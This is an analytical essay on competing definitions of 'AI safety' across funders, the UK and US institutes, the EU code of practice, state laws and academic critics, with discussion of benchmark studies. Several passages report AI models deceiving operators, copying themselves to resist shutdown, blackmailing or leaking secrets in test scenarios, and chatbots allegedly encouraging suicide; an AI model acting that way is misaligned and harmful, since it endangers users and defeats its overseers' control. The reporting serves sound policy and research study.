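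They objected to the summit's guest list and its subject. It was a closed event for about 100 people, and they thought it gave too much influence to the companies that build frontier systems and too little to the workers and communities AI already affects. Their examples of present harms were workers fired by algorithms, loan decisions that depend on a postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They wrote that governments had to deal with these problems to make AI "truly safe", and that doing so would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

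The signatories were therefore claiming the word "safe" for themselves, though most of the foundations that fund research on present harms had avoided it. Their argument is stronger on present harms than on existential risks. A government that already uses automated decisions can hardly leave bias for later, and a regulator that learns to audit hiring software may be better at auditing more advanced systems. But the letter gives no reason for calling existential risks "remote", and some future dangers may need different expertise, since experience with loan decisions would not help much in judging whether a model can design a virus.

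The organisers included some critics. Civil society groups that attended called for rules on established harms in a statement, published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. In the chair's statement afterwards, the UK government reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, and that they had also held a "substantive discussion" of AI's wider effects on society.

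### Britain's institute widens the definition

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and its remit was broader than the summit's agenda. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four subjects for testing:

- capabilities that could help criminals, hackers or weapon makers
- effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
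- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself

It also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the complete loss of human control. The government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* names societal impacts as one of three risk areas in the summit's discussion paper.

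In May 2024 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety". Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines this as reducing the broader risks of using AI in society, beyond the capabilities of any single model. Researchers could propose work on misinformation, labour markets or critical infrastructure, and on "both ongoing and anticipated AI risks". Unlike applicants to Open Philanthropy's governance call, they did not have to connect their work to a global catastrophe.

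The programme's leader, however, came from the existential-risk community, and his background would probably have been a poor guide to the programme's scope. According to Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*, Shahar Avin led the programme on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. Avin also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

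The AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications and chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total for this first phase. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes projects on training union members about AI risks, on privacy in wearable devices and on fake content that could inflame unrest after a security incident. One winner, Jack Stilgoe, had worried in 2023 that a narrow range of interests might capture the taskforce. Even under the wider definition, no project title mentions bias, fairness or discrimination.

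### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would address those through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

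The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which listed bias and systemic discrimination as subjects for early testing. He may have meant that most of the work had always been on misuse and loss of control.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the UK AI Safety Institute had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticises the agency's closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, arguing that AI models are themselves a security risk when armed forces use them.

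After the change, the institute covered crime and security but not discrimination and speech. Kyle named fraud and child sexual abuse among its subjects, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and he set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute's work therefore included present harms as well as future catastrophes, and existential-risk funders have shown little interest in one of those present harms, fraud. Loss of control also stayed in, because Kyle warned that risks might come from "the models themselves".

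Politics explains the new name better than philanthropy does. Fortune compared Kyle's language with that of US vice president JD Vance, who had warned that same week against being too risk-averse about AI. The institute announced the 20 systemic safety grants under its new name, so the wider work did not stop immediately. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* gives its mission as helping governments understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", without specifying which risks.

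### The United States drops both vocabularies

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined the two meanings of safety. It required companies to report on the largest models and told agencies to address discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal justice.

Open Philanthropy was connected to the people working on that order through the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told a meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that RAND "heavily shaped" the order. Matheny's remark is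 good evidence that officials used RAND's work, but weaker evidence of how much that work changed the order, since he was describing his own organisation's success. The order Biden signed was not limited to catastrophic risk.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and that more than a dozen AI fellows went to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) called this influence covert, although Horizon's website listed many of the placements.

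Horizon said that it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Yet Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once, and to the wrong problem. The fellowships gave the funder's network access to the people writing bills, but that does not establish what the fellows wrote or whether lawmakers took their advice.

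President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two months later, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with outside researchers and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June, the administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published in July, told NIST to delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

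The administration was rejecting the language of both AI safety and AI ethics, and it was also hostile to the funders. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called Open Philanthropy's grants "propaganda money" and blamed them for Americans' pessimism about AI. He cited a survey in which 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% of people in China. The survey does not show that the grants caused this difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

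Much of the technical agenda remained. The renamed center kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the *AI Action Plan* called for research on interpretability, control and robustness. According to Granted AI, a site for grant applicants, the NSF, the military research agency DARPA and the center run a 2026 scheme with awards of $750,000 to $3 million. Interpretability researchers could keep their subject and drop the word "safety", while fairness researchers had no similar way to keep theirs.

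### The European code and the international report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities that could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination could plausibly count because it violates a fundamental right.

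Independent experts drafted a code of practice to tell companies how to comply with the EU AI Act. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to a separate list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected that companies would ignore an optional item.

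The final code, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks in areas such as non-discrimination.

Several of the drafters had worked on similar questions in Britain. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. But the act also gave them a reason to move discrimination. A simple scoring program can discriminate as badly as the most advanced model, so the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities, and other parts of the act already cover AI in hiring and credit. A drafter with no connection to existential-risk funders could have made the same choice, although someone more worried about discrimination could have objected that a biased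 general-purpose model can spread its bias to thousands of products at once.

The International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned and Bengio chaired, also grew out of Bletchley. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as weapons and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It keeps labour markets, manipulation and threats to human autonomy, but bias no longer has its own section. One stated reason for this focus is to complement other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel, which is again an argument from neglectedness.

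The 2026 writing group included people from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research, but also from Stanford, the Carnegie Endowment and Demos, a British think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. In an interim update, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) explain that representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gave only technical feedback and that their panel endorses no particular policy. Their participation therefore does not mean that 30 governments adopted the report's scope as their definition of safety.

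### What counts as a catastrophe in state law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk numerically. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June with a similar definition of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

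| | SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025: "critical harm" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Or financial damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| How the model contributes | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escaping the control of its developer or user | The same kinds of weapons; conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it |

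These thresholds are far below extinction. An accident that kills 51 people is not a global catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have built a focus area around it. The laws do, however, share the funders' list of causes.

If an unsupervised AI agent attacked a payment network and caused $1.2 billion in damage, that would meet California's definition even if nobody were hurt. If a chatbot encouraged 60 users to kill themselves and they did so one at a time over a year, the deaths would exceed the threshold but would not qualify, because the law counts deaths from a single incident and does not list encouraging suicide as a cause. Hiring software that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not qualify either.

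One link to existential-risk funders is on the public record. The lobbying arm of their grantee, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a similar definition of critical harm. This helped put that kind of threshold before legislators, but Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53, the law that passed, drew on their report.

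State and federal officials have used older laws to address harms that these definitions leave out. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's lawsuit in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, 2026).

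In these cases, a product is "safe" if it does not injure the person using it, as with a toy or a medicine. The attorneys general did not need a new definition of AI safety, because consumer law already forbids companies from misleading customers about a product's dangers. If they win, developers may have to spend more on this kind of safety than SB 53 requires them to spend on catastrophic risk.

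### Sorting the cases

The cases fall into four groups, though some belong in two. In direct adoption, documents show that the official definition came from the funders or their grantees. In independent agreement, an institution drew a similar line for its own reasons. In widening, an institution included harms that the funders' rules left out, and in rejection, it dropped the label or the aims.

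| Case | Group | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSF programme, 2023 | Direct adoption, in part | Open Philanthropy was a partner, but the call required no link to catastrophe |
| Bletchley agenda, 2023 | Direct adoption and independent agreement | Grantees advised the government, as did intelligence officials and AI companies |
| UK institute, 2023–24 | Widening | Discrimination, privacy, misinformation and work were in scope |
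| UK institute, 2025 | Rejection of the label, independent agreement on weapons | Ministers chose "security" and added ordinary crime |
| US federal government, 2025 | Rejection of the label, independent agreement on weapons | The administration opposed the funders but kept similar tests |
| EU code, 2025 | Independent agreement, mostly | The AI Act's own wording favoured risks specific to advanced models |
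| International report, 2026 | Independent agreement, mostly | It left some subjects to other bodies but kept jobs and autonomy |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Direct adoption, in part | A grantee backed an earlier bill, but the final thresholds are much lower than global catastrophe |
| Lawsuits and FTC inquiry, 2026 | Widening | Officials applied consumer law to present harms |

Only the NSF programme had a funder's name on its official text. The influences on the Bletchley agenda are the hardest to trace, because people often belonged to more than one of the groups that could have shaped it.

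### Whether governments would have drawn the line anyway

Defenders of the funders can reply that governments had enough reasons of their own. ChatGPT's release surprised ministers, and Donelan called it a "Sputnik moment for humanity". The heads of the AI companies warned Sunak in person. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* quotes the official account of a meeting at which they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Security agencies also had their own concerns. Before the summit, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* announced a report that drew on intelligence assessments and warned that AI would make attackers more effective.

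This reply is convincing for misuse. Governments worried about biological weapons and hackers long before Open Philanthropy existed. The Trump administration is especially strong evidence because it distrusted the funders and dropped their vocabulary, yet still wanted to know whether models could help people make weapons.

The reply explains the timing of the change in Britain less well. The government's white paper on AI in March 2023 barely mentioned existential risk, although ChatGPT had been out for four months. Ministers' language changed that spring, as the warnings multiplied. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalls that when Sunak announced the summit in June, hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety had organised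 the statement months after receiving its grant from Open Philanthropy.

The companies' warnings were not independent of the funders either, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the funders, some of the companies' executives might have said something different, or said it later.

The funders' influence is easiest to trace in tests for loss of control. ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to copy themselves and cope with obstacles. The taskforce made ARC Evals a partner in September 2023. Two months later the British government said its new institute would test, among other things, whether models could "autonomously replicate" and adapt to human attempts to intervene. Intelligence agencies had long experience with weapons and hacking but little with software that might resist being switched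 off. Without the researchers supported by existential-risk funders, Britain would probably still have tested models for help with weapons in 2023, but it might not have tested whether they could copy themselves.

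## Whether the narrow definition is justified

Funders, governments and companies have used "AI safety" in both the narrow and the broad sense, so usage can't show which is better. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in detail for the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?*.

### Two definitions and two tests

They call the broad definition the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect many researchers would agree with this definition if asked. But they argue that the same researchers often use a narrower one in practice, the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems.

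Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that the narrow usage of "AI safety" is familiar by quoting how people in the field describe it. The Alignment Forum, for example, explains that it exists because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not survey anyone, so these quotations don't show how common the usage is.

They then give two purposes for a concept of AI safety. It should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together and help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

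Critics of the narrow definition point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and that methods such as interpretability have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. A definition that separates the two hides this shared cause. Technical safety research also shares the aim of preventing harm with research on bias, privacy and misinformation.

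This is a good argument about methods, but both definitions sort research by its purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that under the narrow definition, two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentions future catastrophe would count. The Safety Conception has a milder version of the same problem. If two teams make a chatbot harder to confuse, one to protect its users and the other to sell more subscriptions, only the first is doing AI safety under that definition.

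The argument about reducing harm compares two hypothetical research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The other automatically gives present harms a lower priority and leaves experts on those harms out of policy discussions. The first should prevent more harm because it can choose from all projects.

Any restriction on topics would hurt a community that could always pick the best project. Real funders can't rank every project accurately, though, and a specialist may choose better from a shorter list. Open Philanthropy left some topics out of its 2025 call partly because its staff did not know enough to judge them.

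Harding and Kirk-Giannini also answer the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. They argue that work on catastrophic harm would keep its priority only if it was shown to deserve it. They suspect that it is no more valuable than other work, though they offer no estimate. Karnofsky's rough calculation in 2016 suggested the opposite. Someone who accepts his figures could adopt the Safety Conception, call an audit of hiring software "AI safety", and still spend the whole budget on preventing extinction.

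Even the Safety Conception leaves out a good deal of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give several examples:

- **Power and legitimacy.** A city might use accurate software to allocate housing without ever asking residents whether it should. The objection is about authority, and it would stand even if the software harmed nobody.
- **Transparency for its own sake.** A rejected borrower may deserve an explanation even if it does nothing to prevent future mistakes.
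- **Justice.** Holding someone responsible for a past injury is a different goal from preventing the next one.
- **Human flourishing.** Some researchers want to use AI to create better forms of political representation, for example.

They also think that research questioning whether fairness can be measured at all may fall outside AI safety, because safety researchers usually assume that harms can be measured. So a fairness researcher could reasonably decline the AI safety label.

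Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask only that funders be open to research that is not presented as reducing catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had already partly done this in 2020, when Muehlhauser wrote that grantees' motives did not matter. But it still judged their work by its effect on catastrophic risk, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would change that criterion.

### Whose terms, and whose ideology

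Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, made a different objection in *Science* in 2023, as Britain was preparing its summit. Their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current harms. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

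The Edinburgh Futures Institute illustrates the point with car design. Engineers with deep but narrow expertise made wrong assumptions about male and female bodies, and the cars they designed killed women at much higher rates than men. More engineering of the same kind would not have helped, because the engineers did not know what they were missing.

Lazar and Nelson's argument for a sociotechnical approach is mainly about how people study safety, and it leaves open which harms they should study. A funder that cares only about engineered pandemics still needs to know how laboratories order DNA and who would notice a suspicious purchase. It could accept most of the argument and still reject hiring audits. Open Philanthropy's governance call was already partly sociotechnical, with sections on law, company practice and international cooperation.

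The question in their title is harder for funders to answer. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting at Stanford, which Lazar helped organise, between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. One of the hosts, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, noted afterwards that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. A funder that acted on this would have to change who reviews proposals as well as which topics are eligible. Among the existential-risk funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has come closest, by choosing separate evaluators for its Fairness Track.

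In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and criticise the beliefs behind the field. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also say the language of "safety" helps those people "evade accountability".

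Where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. If an advanced AI system could help someone start a pandemic, that danger would exist regardless of what the first people to worry about it believed. Globaia also points out in its notes on the paper that not everyone near these movements holds all seven sets of beliefs.

The charge about accountability doesn't depend on the history. If Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI mainly helped the company recruit and grow, the "safety" label provided a respectable reason to speed up the AI development that the funder feared. Critics inside the AI safety community could make that complaint too.

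Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build one that does everything. Their proposal would reduce catastrophic risks as well as present ones. It conflicts more with AI companies' plans than with a narrow definition of safety.

### The case for a specialised funder

Existential-risk funders can argue that leaving bias out of their grants does not imply that bias is harmless, just as a charity that funds only cancer research does not imply that heart disease is harmless. For ten years Open Philanthropy called its focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a name that did not imply it covered all of AI safety. In its 2025 technical call, it described the 21 areas as ones that "we think offer high leverage", not as a full account of the field.

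The defence is weaker for the call's title, which used the term "AI safety research" without qualification. A cancer charity that advertised grants for "medical research" and then rejected cardiologists would cause some confusion, and more if it were the country's largest medical funder.

Berger and Oehlsen also appeal to market failure. They argue that philanthropists should fund work that matters to society but earns companies too little, and that companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in preventing the worst risks. This argument works well against funding research on hallucination, since customers notice wrong answers and may switch to a competitor. It works less well against funding research on bias. Employers buy hiring software, while the applicants it wrongly rejects are not customers and may not know it exists. The seller therefore has little commercial reason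 to reduce bias, although discrimination law gives it some reason to do so.

Berger and Oehlsen also say that they fund people who disagree with them. They supported two groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models make biological attacks easier, and awarded the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their views on AI risk. This is good evidence that they are open-minded about the size of catastrophic risks, but no evidence about whether they would fund someone who thinks smaller harms deserve the money more.

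A broad label might also draw money towards problems that others already fund. This argument for the narrow definition is now weaker within philanthropy, because existential-risk funders now have larger budgets than the foundations concerned with present harms.

### When ordinary improvement passes as safety

The best argument for some narrow definition concerns measurement. If any improvement that reduces harm counts as safety, a company can train a larger model, find that it makes fewer mistakes, and announce progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, would let a company do this.

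They took 26 chat models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and calculated the weighted total that best captured the differences between the models. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on each safety benchmark.

Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, 0% if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Two models are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is

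1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9, or 90%.

A safety test with a correlation that high would reveal little that the capability tests had not. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For every benchmark in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
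| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Bias, in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
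| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. Benchmarks for alignment and scalable oversight, two subjects central to the narrow field, were among those that measured it most, while the three main bias tests were not. If a narrow definition is meant to keep out ordinary product improvement, then based on these results it would exclude some of the work existential-risk funders support before it excluded fairness research.

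The figures are rough, since with 26 models a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 60%. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that measured nothing would have one too.

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" names grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, because researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, itself an Open Philanthropy grantee. The paper advises safety researchers to put less effort into problems that larger models will probably solve anyway. Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason the next year for preferring research on "competent violations" to research on mistakes.

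A high correlation suggests that the improvement would probably have come without a safety grant. The improvement can still be valuable, since a patient is better off with a chatbot that gives fewer wrong doses, whatever caused the change.

### What later studies of benchmarks found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. For bias, a test's design mattered more than its subject. A model's rank on one benchmark's gender questions was closer to its rank on the same benchmark's race questions than to its rank on another benchmark's gender questions.

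They also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model has only become better at reading the question. Ren and colleagues had similarly warned about BBQ's unambiguous questions, on which scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

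Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, had the opposite problem. The model must guess from personal details, including race and sex, whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and it loses points for differences between groups. Models with more knowledge tended to score worse, perhaps because they had learned more about existing inequality.

One of the researchers was Angelina Wang, who acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving as well as from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

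Capability seems to be a poor guide to whether an AI agent is safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). Among 21 models, they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. With more models added, for a total of 40, that correlation shrank to −0.16, so the earlier result may have been partly chance. But neither figure suggests that this kind of misconduct is less common in more knowledgeable models.

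### Whether mistakes fade as models improve

Enough time has passed to check how Open Philanthropy's 2025 forecast about incompetent failures is doing.

On factual questions, it is doing fairly well. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult questions, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The top score was 33 by spring 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44 later that year (GPT-6 Astra).

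Readers can also use the published figures to calculate how often models were wrong, because the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in the spring, answered 57% of the questions correctly and scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis, so it was wrong on 37%. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate on a later Artificial Analysis list, answered 67% correctly and scored 43, so it was wrong on 24%.

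Most of that improvement came from greater knowledge. When GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time (37 out of 43) instead of declining. For Claude Fable 5.1, this "hallucination rate" was still about 73% (24 out of 33). The rate does not depend simply on capability. On the newest version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists two Gemini 4 models with the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions, which is honest but not very useful.

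Other tests give mixed results. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations on subjects such as legal cases, found that more capable models hallucinated less. Within the Claude 4.5 family, for example, the largest model hallucinated least. But letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found that models trained to reason step by step hallucinated more than those that were not. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence for that pattern but notes that researchers dispute whether it holds for fully trained models.

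There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that hallucination will disappear by itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the usual training objectives would produce some errors even if the training data contained none. Still, Gemini 4's low rate suggests that developers can greatly reduce hallucination, and they have commercial reasons to try. So the forecast was roughly right about the direction, and Open Philanthropy was probably right to expect companies to do much of this work without its grants.

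There is no comparable record for bias, because the tests give conflicting results. Ren and colleagues found little connection between bias and capability in 2024. Better reasoning improves scores on one benchmark, but that benchmark may not measure bias. On DecodingTrust-Fair, more knowledge seems to make results worse. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately. Open Philanthropy never predicted that bias would fade, but there is no good evidence for leaving it out on the grounds that it will.

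### Where the two sides differ

The two groups differ least over methods. Both need benchmarks that measure what they are meant to and ways to interpret a model's internal workings. The 2024 *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the groups but finds considerable overlap in what they hope AI will do for people.

Competition for money is real but easy to exaggerate. If Open Philanthropy had never funded AI safety, Tuna and Moskovitz would probably have given the money to other causes, such as biosecurity or global health, rather than to fairness research. Competition is stronger when time or staff is fixed. A summit lasts two days, and a government institute can hire only so many evaluators. Lazar and Nelson's observation about companies cutting trust and safety teams fits this pattern, though companies could have made those cuts to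 save money, regardless of what they spent on AI safety.

No definition of AI safety will resolve the disagreement about how much weight to give a small chance of extinction. A longtermist and a civil rights lawyer could agree on every fact about a biased hiring tool, and both call it unsafe, but still disagree about whether work on it should take priority over work on engineered pandemics.

In Tech Policy Press, Victor Zhenyi Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that different communities can use together without agreeing on its exact meaning. This looseness let Biden's executive order cover both civil rights and biological weapons under one heading, which gave supporters of each a reason to back it. But a model could satisfy the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included discrimination under safety, and still cause the kind of disaster that California's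 SB 1047 was meant to prevent, while a model that poses no such risk could still violate the Blueprint.

Some critics of the narrow definition would rather drop the word "safety" altogether. Many people applauded when Kamala Harris widened "AI safety" in 2023 to include threats to individuals and communities, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, was uneasy that Harris's speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". The gaps that Harding and Kirk-Giannini found in their own definition give some support to that unease, because a policy that aims only at safety may never address who should have power over a system.

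A more precise name would remove some of the confusion. The Future of Life Institute calls the subject of its fellowships "AI existential safety", so a fairness researcher can see at once that the money is for something else. This would not satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who object to a separate discipline for catastrophic risk under any name, but it might satisfy a researcher whose only complaint is that the term "AI safety" excludes their work.
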